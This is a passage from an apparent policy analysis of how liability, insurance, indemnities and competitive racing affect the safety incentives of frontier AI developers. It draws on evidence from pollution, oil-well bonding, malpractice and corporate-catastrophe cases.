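A lawsuit can hurt a company even if the victims never collect most of what it owes them. The company has to pay lawyers, and its executives may spend months preparing for hearings instead of running the business. The victims' lawyers can demand internal documents, which may alarm customers and investors. If a manager ignored a warning from the safety team, that may come out in court and could damage the manager's reputation long after the company has gone.

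Miceli and Segerson show that once an accident would use up all of a company's assets, its own legal costs have no effect on how much care it takes. Suppose the company would spend $2 billion defending itself after the $1,000 billion accident. It would lose all $50 billion of its assets with or without the legal bill, which would only reduce what the victims received to $48 billion. Legal costs do add to deterrence when the company would survive the accident. If it faced a 2 per cent chance each year of a $10 billion accident, and would spend another $2 billion on its defence, halving that chance would be worth $120 million a year to it, compared with $100 million if it had no legal costs.

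After a ruinous accident, then, lawsuits add to deterrence mainly by threatening the careers and reputations of the people in charge, since the company has nothing left to lose. But journalists and legislators would investigate a catastrophe even if nobody sued, so managers would face much of the embarrassment without a lawsuit. Lawsuits can also force a private company to hand over its records, which journalists cannot do. However, bankruptcy usually halts individual lawsuits while a court deals with all the claims together, so the managers might never have to answer for their decisions at a trial.

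## How much AI companies stand to lose

The company with $50 billion is hypothetical, and most real AI companies are now richer. Whether they are judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. A company that could never pay for the damage from a pandemic might easily pay for the damage from a week-long power cut.

In a 2025 paper on insurance, Trout tested whether each leading developer could absorb a sudden liability of $20 billion. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance against AI risks, but other organisations funded the research. The $20 billion is roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for any one company, even across several policies. Because the figure is based on insurance limits rather than on how much harm AI could do, a company can pass the test and still be judgment-proof against a catastrophe.

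In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid $20 billion, since each had net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout thought that paying that much would probably bankrupt smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere. It would probably also bankrupt Anthropic, then valued by investors at about $60 billion, unless they gave it more money. OpenAI's survival was uncertain, because its investors might either rescue it or rush to sell. Trout considered Elon Musk's xAI safer, partly because Musk was worth about $374 billion, though limited liability would have prevented victims from claiming that money unless Musk offered it.

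### The test with newer figures

Anthropic would now pass. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October securities filing as showing $131 billion on hand. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports that it sold about $79 billion of shares to the public in November and that partners including Google and Nvidia agreed to buy another $26 billion. That would leave it with roughly $230 billion, allowing for some spending since October. The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but most of that loss came from how it accounted for convertible notes and used no cash.

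OpenAI would probably pass too. It had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, according to 慢富生活 (2026), in *OpenAI账面超千亿现金，照现在的烧钱速度还能撑多久？*, but this is a weak source for such an important number: an AI-written article on the Chinese site Sina Finance that credits the news agency Cailian Press. OpenAI is also spending quickly. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports a forecast of another $40 billion in 2027. Raising money has also become harder. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports that the company was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round in December, and that it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

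The table shows roughly how much of the damages each company could pay if the bill arrived today.

| Company | What it could draw on | $1 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta (each) | Net assets in the hundreds of billions (mid-2025) | All | All | All | Perhaps 20% or more |
| Anthropic | About $230 billion in cash (late 2026) | All | All | All | About 23% |
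| OpenAI | Over $100 billion in cash (September 2026) | All | All | All, but only just | About 10% |

The rows are not quite comparable, because net assets include data centres that might fetch much less in a forced sale, while the cash figures ignore debts. Investors value each of the three technology companies in the trillions, so these companies could also borrow or sell shares, and could probably pay more than their net assets.

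*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) argues that no AI company could be expected to cover damages on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, or the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. This is clearly right about the pandemic, since Anthropic's cash would cover less than 2 per cent of that cost. But it is doubtful about the hurricane, which Anthropic and at least some of the large technology companies could now pay for.

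The first official's premise therefore fails for a large range of serious accidents. If an AI agent caused $20 billion of damage, the accident would be among the worst industrial accidents in history, and all five companies could probably pay for it. Even if the $1,000 billion accident were the only risk, a company with $230 billion at stake would buy four of the safety programmes described earlier instead of two.

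### Why a trillion-dollar company cannot pay a trillion dollars

Anthropic's shares were worth about $1,400 billion in early December, according to Dina. That might seem enough to pay $1,000 billion in damages.

A valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and for a young company it mostly reflects profits that investors hope to see years from now. Victims can't collect profits the company hasn't earned. After a catastrophe, customers would leave, regulators might order the company to switch off its models, and staff could leave too. Trout points out that AI start-ups own little besides software, brands and their employees' knowledge, and that California does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. In 2023, within days of a boardroom dispute, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to move to Microsoft.

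A company can raise cash by selling new shares, but this works badly when it owes more than it is worth. Suppose an accident cut Anthropic's value from $1,400 billion to $400 billion, including its cash, before counting what it owed victims. If it owed them $20 billion, investors would still buy new shares, because about $380 billion would be left for shareholders. If it owed $1,000 billion, nobody would buy them, because the new money would go to the victims. Trout's suggestion that Anthropic or OpenAI might raise the money is reasonable for a $20 billion liability, but not for a catastrophe.

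A court would have little else to seize from OpenAI. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that the company had no debt and had spent only $46 million in a quarter on buildings and equipment. OpenAI mostly pays other companies for computing, so it would have few data centres to sell.

Those suppliers might also compete with victims for the cash. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030, and Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended filing shows $895.4 billion. When a bankrupt company abandons a contract, the supplier can usually claim damages alongside the other unsecured creditors. If suppliers could claim $200 billion and victims $1,000 billion, Anthropic's $230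 billion would pay both groups 19 cents on the dollar, compared with 23 cents if only the victims had claims. Suppliers would normally lose much less than the full value of their contracts, because they could rent the machines to somebody else. But if demand for AI computing collapsed after the disaster and they claimed all $895 billion, everyone would get about 12 cents.

Delay could reduce the payment further, because a large lawsuit can last for years and the company might keep losing money in the meantime. If OpenAI had $100 billion on the day of the accident and went on losing $40 billion a year, it would have $20 billion left at the end of a two-year case.

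All this affects victims more than it affects deterrence, because shareholders don't care which creditors receive the money they have lost. In the example, the accident and the lawsuits together would cost Anthropic's shareholders the whole $1,400 billion. That is more than the harm to the victims, so shareholders have a strong reason to want a careful company. But $1,000 billion of it would disappear even if nobody sued, because the customers and future profits would be gone. Only the remaining $400 billion depends on liability. This might surprise both officials, because the company has far more to lose than its cash, but a promise to pay its damages would not cover most of the loss.

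### What insurance would add

Insurance currently adds very little to these sums. CSIS cites reports that OpenAI has about $300 million of cover, which is 1.5 per cent of $20 billion, though Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that the figures are disputed. Specialist AI insurers offer each customer at most $25 million to $50 million of cover.

Ordinary business insurance policies currently cover more AI harm than insurers intended. According to Trout, insurance brokers expect these policies to pay for most of the problems so far, such as chatbots that give false information, because few policies mention AI. But CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that applied in 2026 to exclude AI losses from upcoming policies, and state regulators have approved most such requests. Approval allows insurers to add the exclusions but doesn't require it, so businesses will find out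 what coverage they have lost when their policies come up for renewal. The exclusions mainly affect companies that use AI rather than those that develop it. A business that cannot claim on its own policy might be more inclined to sue the developer, but developers often cap their liability to customers by contract.

Catastrophes would be mostly uninsured even without the new exclusions. Trout expects existing policies to exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, which include several of the disasters people worry about most. Policies also have a per-claim limit, the most an insurer will pay for a single mistake. If the limit is $5 million and a data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million for all of them together. This seriously restricts an AI developer's coverage, because one fault in a model could harm a very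 large number of people in the same way, and an insurer might count the fault as one mistake.

Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that the company's filing warned investors its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for harm from AI incidents. Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully cover even the company's much smaller $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The filing also disclosed uncapped indemnities, presumably for customers, which add to what the company could owe.

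With so little insurance available, Anthropic and OpenAI have both considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits, according to Semafor. This is called self-insurance. It doesn't help victims of a catastrophe, because it adds no money to what the company already has. But it avoids moral hazard, because the company bears the full cost of any accident it can afford.

### Racing to avoid failure

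Trout's main conclusion from the test was that limited assets are not the biggest problem. Trout thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, because the race for market share matters more to them. This is only an intuition, but simple arithmetic supports it.

Suppose a company will be worth $200 billion if it wins the race and nothing if it loses. If it were certain to win, a ruinous accident would cost it $200 billion. If it has only a one in four chance of winning, the same accident costs it $50 billion on average, because it would have had a three in four chance of failing anyway. At the usual 1 per cent yearly risk, it would then buy two of the $100 million safety programmes instead of four.

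Racing also makes care more expensive. Suppose the first programme takes a few months, and the delay reduces the company's chance of winning from 25 per cent to 24 per cent. The delay costs the company an expected $2 billion (0.01 × $200 billion), while halving the risk of the accident saves it only about $250 million. The company would reject the programme even if it were free. It would also reject any other programme with the same benefit that lowered its chance of winning by more than an eighth of a percentage point.

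The first of these discounts does not apply to Anthropic's $1,400 billion, because the share price is an average of the good and bad outcomes and so already allows for the chance that Anthropic loses. Managers who are more pessimistic than their investors would still think they had less to lose. How much a company loses by delaying depends instead on how close its competitors are, and can be large whatever the company is worth. A company with a comfortable lead could wait and would have a lot to protect, so the pressure to move quickly is greatest on a company that is falling behind.

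Anthropic's filing shows some of this pressure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company told investors it may delay or withhold a model if tests show it needs more work, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI development, and will slow down only if the whole industry does. Friedman quotes Musk making a similar argument about whether to compete at all. Musk had been reluctant to build advanced AI and humanoid robots, but decided that "it's happening whether I do it or not".

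Some evidence also suggests that companies neglect the worst risks. Trout cites press reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and notes that OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling superhuman AI. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70 per cent said the field should give safety research more priority. This doesn't prove that competition is to blame, since a company with no competitors might also underinvest in preventing harm to strangers. Competition does encourage safety improvements that customers notice, such as fixing chatbots that make things up.

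### A contractor with almost nothing to lose

Even the richest AI company could have very little at stake if it ran an AGI project for a government through a separate company. The United States runs its nuclear weapons laboratories under a government-owned, contractor-operated arrangement, in which the state owns the facility and a private firm runs it. For an AGI project, the government might own the buildings, the chips and the model. The contractor could be a new company created only for this job, with some staff, a little cash and the right to a yearly fee.

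Suppose such a contractor has $100 million in cash and expects $50 million a year in fees for the remaining five years of its contract. An accident could then cost it at most $350 million. If it did $1 billion of harm, victims could collect a tenth of what they were owed, and if it did $1,000 billion, they could collect one cent of every $100. The first safety programme, worth $5 billion a year to society, would be worth only $1.75 million a year to the contractor.

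The contractor may nevertheless be willing to run the programme, because the government often reimburses the operator's costs under contracts of this kind. If the government pays for safety, the contractor saves nothing by cutting it. It would still resist precautions that cost it money the government doesn't reimburse, such as a bonus for finishing on time. Fear of liability would not persuade it to postpone a training run if waiting brought a benefit of only $1.75 million and lost it a $10 million bonus. How careful it is would depend mostly on what the government agrees to pay for and reward.

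As the first official says, an indemnity for this contractor would remove hardly any incentive. But the incentive is small only because the parent company put so little money into the contractor and the government accepted this. If the parent had $230 billion and guaranteed the contractor's debts, the same programme would be worth more than $1 billion a year to the two companies, and replacing the guarantee with an indemnity would remove a large incentive.

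## What happens to care when firms have less to lose

In 1998 a US Supreme Court ruling had much the same effect as cancelling parent companies' guarantees for thousands of industrial plants at once. The parent companies then had less to lose from pollution. The plants' response is some of the best evidence on whether a company's care depends on how much it stands to lose.

### When a parent company no longer has to pay

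The case, United States v. Bestfoods, concerned Superfund, the federal law that makes the owner or operator of a toxic site pay to clean it up. Before the ruling, when a subsidiary owned the site and had too little money, courts in some parts of the country made its parent company pay if the parent had controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. Courts elsewhere did so only when the parent had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. A parent that supervises a subsidiary in the ordinary way, by appointing its directors and approving its budgets, now does not have to pay unless it ran the polluting site itself.

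The ruling changed the law for about half of the plants that report toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares the newly protected plants with plants that had the same parents, or handled the same chemicals, in places where parents already had this protection. Over the next five years, the newly protected plants increased their toxic ground pollution by 5 to 9 per cent relative to the others, and by about 17 per cent where the parent's shares traded publicly. These percentages are rough, because nearly 85 per cent of the records show no ground pollution, and the estimates combine plants that began dumping waste with plants that dumped more.

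Plants made fewer improvements to their production processes, such as modifying equipment to waste less. Akey and Appel found no clear change in output or employment, so the extra pollution did not come from extra production. Process improvements fell by 16 to 35 per cent depending on the statistical model, although the paper's introduction puts the fall at 15 to 17 per cent. Plants improved everyday practices such as maintenance schedules and record-keeping about as often as before, and these improvements are presumably cheaper. A company with less to lose may therefore keep its cheapest precautions and drop the ones that liability had only just made worth paying for.

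Other explanations look unlikely. Plants without a parent company, which the ruling could not have affected, did not pollute more. The increase came from subsidiaries with below-median credit scores, which were the most likely to run out of money and leave the parent to pay. But Akey and Appel warn that the subsidiaries in these narrower comparisons also differed in other ways.

The ruling gave the parents something like a free indemnity, because a public fund can pay for a cleanup when the polluter cannot. The indemnity was only partial, since the subsidiaries could still lose everything they owned and other laws still governed how working plants disposed of waste. Investors apparently did not think the parents had gained much. Shares in the most affected companies did about 1 per cent better than the others around the oral argument, with no further difference when the court ruled. If a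 change worth about 1 per cent of a company was enough to raise pollution by 5 to 9 per cent, a full indemnity for a solvent company could raise it considerably more.

The average Superfund cleanup costs $43 million, which many parent companies could afford. The Bestfoods evidence therefore concerns parents that no longer had to pay for harm they could afford. It does not directly show how companies behave when the harm would bankrupt the parent as well as the subsidiary.

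### When small companies have to put up money

Texas changed incentives in the opposite direction. About four-fifths of the state's oil and gas operators took in less than about $1 million a year, and a fifth took in less than $27,000. Operators have to plug a well at the end of its life so that it does not pollute groundwater or leak methane. This typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. An operator without the money could go bankrupt and abandon the well, which the industry calls orphaning it.

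In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring operators to obtain a bond or insurance for environmental costs they might be unable to pay. Insurers based the price on each operator's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). The state applied the rule to each operator when its annual licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects.

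Many small operators left the industry. The table gives Boomhower's estimates of the share that left each year, with years running from March to February.

| Operators | Year before the rule | Year the rule took effect | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Operators that left under the new rule also orphaned fewer wells. Among the smallest 80 per cent of operators, those that left before the rule applied had orphaned about nine wells for every 100 leases they ran, and those that left afterwards had orphaned about three. The largest operators had orphaned fewer than two before the rule, and their rate changed too little to distinguish from chance. Across the industry, violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24 per cent.

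Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 per cent. The fall was 51 per cent when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison to allow for industry-wide changes. This effect is very large, but it is the least certain one. The blowout records could not be matched reliably to individual operators, so nobody can check whether the small operators accounted for the improvement.

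Some of these gains came because the operators with the worst records left and larger companies with better records took over most of the production that small ones gave up. The law also gave small operators something to lose and gave insurers a reason to look at how they worked. The results do not separate these two effects, so they are weaker evidence about exposure alone than the Bestfoods results are.

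### When companies pass the danger on

A company can also respond to liability by giving the dangerous work to a firm with less to lose. White's data on public companies could not show whether hazardous work moved to small private firms, but an older study looked for this shift.

In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied diseases that appear long after workers are exposed to a hazard. By the time the workers sue, a small company may have closed and paid out its money. A large company can therefore reduce its liability by leaving the hazardous task to small ones. They used data on new small firms between 1967 and 1980 and linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky industries.

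The number of new firms is an indirect measure of care, though, since people start small companies for many reasons. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of state pollution laws, also casts some doubt on the pattern. It found that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes under strict liability, but that their number had not necessarily grown. It also found that strict liability made pollution releases rarer and less severe overall, once it accounted for the possibility that pollution influences which states adopt strict liability. So even if some hazards moved to poorer firms, this did not cancel out the benefits of liability.

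Newer evidence comes from *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026), which tracked American oil and gas wells as companies sold them to one another. Low-earning wells are sold especially often and tend to go to companies with lower revenue. After a sale, wells produce about as much as before, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. The steady output suggests that the buyers are not simply better at getting oil out of old wells, although they might still run them more cheaply.

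The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a much larger figure, with one more layer of companies in a corporate group associated with 39 per cent more toxic emissions. But a group planning to pollute has a reason to add layers first, so the layers may not have caused the pollution. In the Bestfoods case, a court changed the companies' exposure to liability, so it is much easier to tell cause from effect.

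Both officials from the opening example can cite these studies. Small Texas companies walked away from their wells before 2002, which supports the official who thinks liability hardly deters an operator without money. The official who worries about removing liability can cite Bestfoods, after which companies relieved of a cost took less care to avoid it. These findings are consistent because removing liability can make a company less careful only if the liability was making it careful. Indemnifying an AGI contractor with $100 million would be like promising to plug a tiny Texas operator's wells, when the operator was never going to pay for much of the work. Indemnifying a company with $230 billion, or a parent that had guaranteed its contractor's debts, would be closer to Bestfoods.

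### People who were already insured

An indemnified company would face lawsuits without having to pay the damages. Most American doctors are already close to that position. Insurance pays their damages, and Nora Freeman Engstrom noted in a 2015 review for the legal site Jotwell that an individual doctor's premium doesn't usually rise after a claim. Only about 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence sue. If lawsuits still change how doctors work, promising to pay someone's damages leaves them under some pressure to take care.

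In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied how liability affects care, using military patients treated between 2003 and 2013. During that period, active-duty soldiers treated at military hospitals could not sue anyone for negligence. Their families and retired soldiers could, as could anyone treated at a civilian hospital under contract to the military. Frakes and Gruber compared active-duty soldiers treated on and off base, and used the other patients to allow for differences between the two kinds of hospital. They also looked at soldiers who had to switch to civilian hospitals because their base hospital closed.

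Both methods showed that patients who could not sue received about 5 per cent less inpatient care. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) also reports that they had 22 per cent less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no sign that these patients did worse, judging by deaths and returns to hospital, but did not consider this conclusive. They also caution that military doctors are more likely to be salaried and that soldiers are healthier than most patients.

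A soldier's family member who is injured at a military hospital brings the claim against the United States, so the government pays (Congressional Research Service, 2021). The doctors had something close to an indemnity when they treated families and something close to immunity when they treated soldiers. They treated the two groups differently, which suggests that a lawsuit can influence people who will not have to pay for it. However, the extra testing had no measurable benefit. Lawsuits may have led doctors to do things that would look careful in court, and an AI company under the same pressure might do the same.

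Another study suggests that liability does protect patients. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped the damages patients could win for non-financial harm such as pain. An early version of the study, which Engstrom reviewed, compared hospitals in these states with hospitals in 26 others. Preventable injuries rose by 10 to 15 per cent in the states with new caps. The increase was gradual, and deaths did not rise. The published version, *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022), also reports increases in certain non-fatal injuries. The data come from hospital bills, which miss many injuries, and Zabinski and Black accept that some other change in health care could be responsible.

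Most of the medical research finds a weaker link between liability and quality of care. Mello, Frakes and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020) and concluded that greater liability was generally not associated with better care. Of 12 studies that used measures such as patient safety or satisfaction, seven found no link and five found one in some of their analyses. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published alongside the review, objects that the review pooled major and minor legal changes with other measures of risk, such as insurance premiums, and that this may have hidden real effects.

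Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found no decline in care after states capped damages, but they did find signs of improvement when the law began to require a higher standard of treatment. Doctors may respond more to the law's requirements than to the amount of money at stake, which is plausible if insurers are paying.

Studies may find that liability makes no difference to doctors because professional pride keeps them careful whatever the law does, in which case an indemnity would be fairly harmless. Or insurance may already have removed most of the incentive to take care, so cutting damages had little further effect. The medical studies cannot rule out this second explanation, which would suggest that indemnities could also weaken that incentive.

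Evidence outside medicine is also mixed. Some places stopped most injured motorists from suing the driver at fault and had insurance pay instead. Engstrom reports that some researchers found more road deaths after New Zealand and Quebec did this, while others found no effect in American states. Rubin and Shepherd found that the limits American states placed on lawsuits between 1981 and 2000 were associated with an estimated 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding motor accidents. They suggest that lower liability costs may have made medicines and safety equipment cheaper, or that people took more care of themselves. Neither effect would do much to protect strangers from an AI catastrophe.

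Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argue that liability may not be worth its cost for widely sold products, since customers avoid dangerous products and regulators police them anyway. This is a serious objection to liability for a faulty chatbot, but not for an escaped model, because its victims would mostly not be the developer's customers.

### From common accidents to rare ones

The harms in all these studies are common compared with the catastrophes at issue. Before the Texas law, a drilling rig in constant use would have had a blowout about once every ten years. Managers in such an industry see accidents, or hear about them from competitors, and can learn the consequences of carelessness. No AI company has had a trillion-dollar accident, so managers at AI companies have to imagine one. If they treat a one-in-1,000 chance as zero, liability for a catastrophe does not deter them, so an indemnity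 would not weaken deterrence. If they dread ruin, they may respond to liability more strongly than the drillers did.

Even people who deal with liability regularly can misjudge it. According to the JAMA editorial, doctors tend to have an incomplete understanding of malpractice law, and their beliefs about it do not match real differences in their exposure to liability. An AI company has better lawyers than most doctors do, but those lawyers have very few precedents to work from.

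The Texas findings about insolvency may carry over better. Shavell's model depends on the ratio of assets to harm, so a small driller with $27,000 a year in revenue and a $180,000 plugging bill is in much the same position as a company with $50 billion in assets facing $1,000 billion in damages. The important difference is that every well eventually needs plugging, so the driller was avoiding a certain expense, while the AI company would be disregarding damages it will probably never owe.

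The plants in the Bestfoods study cut back on better equipment, an ordinary business expense, but the most important precaution for an AI company in a race may be a delay that it would refuse with or without an indemnity. An indemnity might therefore affect its care less than we would expect from the pollution figures. Texas also improved partly because better operators replaced bad ones, which cannot happen if a government has chosen a single company to build AGI.

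The studies' estimates of the effect vary so widely that they would be a poor basis for prediction even without these differences. In the earlier example, expected harm was $2.5 billion a year once the company had bought two safety programmes. If an indemnity raised the risk by 5 per cent, the low end of the Bestfoods estimates, expected harm would rise by about $0.1 billion a year. If it instead reversed an improvement as large as the fall in Texas blowouts, the risk would roughly triple, and expected harm would rise by more than $5 billion a year. The model predicted a larger rise than either, $7.5 billion a year.

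The evidence applies most directly to the smaller accidents that an indemnity might cover. For these, the Bestfoods result suggests that a company relieved of claims it could have paid would take somewhat less care. No study here measures how much of that lost care would also have protected against catastrophes. The closest evidence is from medicine, where injuries rose after states capped damages but deaths did not. This hints that less care over common mistakes need not lead to more of the worst outcomes, but a small rise in deaths would be hard to detect because many patients die of their illness whatever the hospital does.

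### Evidence that would settle it

Catastrophes are too rare for counting them to show whether an indemnity makes operators less careful. Suppose an indemnity doubled each company's yearly chance of a catastrophe from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. If ten companies operated for 20 years, the chance of no catastrophe would be about 82 per cent without the indemnity and 67 per cent with it. Telling the two risks apart reliably would take more than 20,000 company-years under each arrangement.

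Researchers would have to measure precautions instead, as Akey and Appel did when they looked at equipment as well as pollution. For AI developers, the useful records would include how long they test each model, how much they spend on security, how often they delay a release over a safety problem, and how many near misses they have. The records would need to cover the periods before and after a company's liability exposure changed, and ideally include a similar company whose exposure stayed the same. With so few leading developers, such a comparison might never be conclusive, but a large drop in testing soon after an indemnity would be hard to dismiss as coincidence.

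Investigators could also compare safety inspections of a defence contractor's indemnified work with inspections of its other work. Because indemnities are meant for more hazardous work, investigators would have to find jobs that were otherwise alike, such as the same task before and after a contract gained its indemnity.

Changes in insurance may soon allow a cleaner test. Insurers will add any new exclusions for AI losses when policies renew, and renewals are spread across the year, as licence renewals were in Texas. Businesses that use AI would therefore lose cover at different times, for reasons unrelated to how careful they are. If those that had just lost cover began checking their AI systems' work more closely than those still waiting to renew, that would be good evidence that cover had made them less careful. The evidence would concern AI's users and fairly ordinary losses, rather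 than AGI operators and catastrophes, but it would at least be about AI.

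## Whether legal costs, reputation and fear of ruin are enough

A full indemnity would pay the damages a company owes, but it would not bring back customers who left after an accident or save the chief executive's job. Whether indemnified companies stay careful depends on how much they fear these other losses.

### Customers and strangers

Customers can stop buying from an unsafe seller, but that threat is weaker when the people harmed are mostly strangers. When a factory poisons a river, most of the victims live downstream and never bought anything from it, so its sales may hardly fall.

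Economists have used share prices to test whether this difference matters. Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, studied 283 violations by American public companies between 1980 and 1991. They measured how far each company's shares moved over two days when the Wall Street Journal first reported the violation, after allowing for movements in the whole market. This gives investors' estimate of the violation's total cost to the company. They compared it with the legal penalties, which included fines, damages and the cost of cleanup or compliance. Any loss in share value beyond those penalties would be lost reputation, such as profits on future sales that investors no longer expected.

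They found no such difference. Where they knew the actual penalty, it averaged 1.70 per cent of the company's market value, while the shares fell by 1.55 per cent. They did not count lawyers' fees, which would explain even more of the fall.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) reached the same conclusion with a larger sample. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations up to 2000. Shares fell by an average of 1.69 per cent when the first news of a violation was an allegation. Without the cases first reported at settlement, about a fifth of the loss looked like damage to reputation, but this was too small to distinguish from zero. Newer data also show no significant reputational loss on average.

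In fraud cases, by contrast, *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* found that companies lost 38 per cent of their market value when news of their false accounts came out. About two-thirds of that loss came from damage to their reputation, which cost them more than 7.5 times as much as the legal penalties. Product recalls also seriously damage a company's reputation, according to research cited by Lott and colleagues. Fraud and faulty products harm people the company needs, such as investors and customers, who can take their money elsewhere.

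*Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms* gives the same explanation for its results. It looked at 73 environmental incidents at power and oil companies and found no significant overall fall in their share prices. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction* (Flammer, 2013) did find significant falls when American companies behaved irresponsibly towards the environment. But a fall in the share price may only mean that investors expect a fine, so these falls don't show that customers or suppliers left.

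Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues, in *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, found that companies try to repair their reputations after a major violation. They aim these efforts at consumers whatever the violation was, seemingly because consumers' opinions affect their profits, and the people they harmed typically do not benefit.

A developer would probably lose more customers after an AI catastrophe than a factory does after polluting. Customers learn little about the quality of a company's chemicals from a leaking storage tank. But if a model escaped and attacked a hospital, any banks and law firms using the same model would have to worry about what it could do to them. The pollution studies also mostly concern modest harms. The median fine or damage award in the 1999 study was $600,000, and Lott and colleagues accept that reputational losses may have been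 small because the violations did little damage.

*On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions* (Iacobucci, 2014) argues that the damage to a wrongdoer's reputation depends partly on the legal penalty. A company that cut corners when it stood to lose $50 billion looks more reckless than one that had nothing to lose. If people judge companies this way, an indemnity could reduce the harm to a company's reputation as well as pay its damages.

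### Three companies after a catastrophe

BP had a great deal to lose when one of its wells in the Gulf of Mexico blew out in April 2010, destroying the Deepwater Horizon rig and killing 11 workers. American law capped an offshore operator's liability for economic losses at $75 million, excluding clean-up costs, but the cap did not apply to gross negligence or breaches of federal safety rules, and BP waived it within months under heavy political pressure. A federal judge later found the company grossly negligent. By 2018 BP put the total cost, including clean-up, fines and settlements, at more than $65 billion.

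BP paid by selling assets, suspending its dividend and spreading some payments over many years. Trout, who looked briefly at the case, concludes that public charity was quite limited, although BP relied on the government's emergency services. BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, lost his job within six months but left with a year's salary and a large pension. By 2014 he was chairman of the mining company Glencore. Prosecutors charged several employees, but none went to prison.

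The Californian utility PG&E could not pay so easily, and filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 facing perhaps $30 billion in claims over wildfires linked to its equipment. The Camp Fire of 2018 alone killed 85 people. California applies strict liability to such fires, so PG&E would have been liable even if it had been careful. It settled for $25.5 billion, including $13.5 billion, half of it in PG&E shares, for a trust that pays victims. The trust has been able to pay only about 70 per cent of what it decided they were owed. PG&E's shareholders lost most of their money but kept a stake in the company, although victims are normally paid before shareholders in a bankruptcy.

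In 2019 California created a fund of about $21 billion to pay claims from future fires. Roughly half the money comes from utilities' shareholders and half from their customers. A utility that acted imprudently has to repay the fund, but the law limits the repayment if the utility held a safety certificate and did not wilfully disregard safety. In 2025, after a fire near Los Angeles raised fears that claims would empty the fund, the state arranged another $18 billion.

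PG&E's chief executive resigned two weeks before the bankruptcy, with about $2.5 million in severance pay. The company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and paid a fine of about $3.5 million, but prosecutors charged no individuals. Former executives and directors later settled a lawsuit for $117 million, which their insurers paid.

Japanese law made TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, liable without limit for the meltdowns of 2011, but it also provided for government aid if an operator could not pay. The government supplied money for compensation through a new public body, took a majority of TEPCO's voting shares in 2012 and kept the company in business. By 2023 the government estimated the total bill at ¥23.4 trillion, or about $160 billion. Japan's Board of Audit calculated in November 2026 that the state would not recover the money it had passed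 to TEPCO until the 2050 financial year at the earliest, and that recovery would take 15 years longer if TEPCO's share price stayed where it was, as 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026) reports. FACTA's *東電「外部資本注入」／ろくな実績なき「横尾敬介新会長」抜擢の怪* (2026) describes the company as effectively bankrupt and still looking for outside investors.

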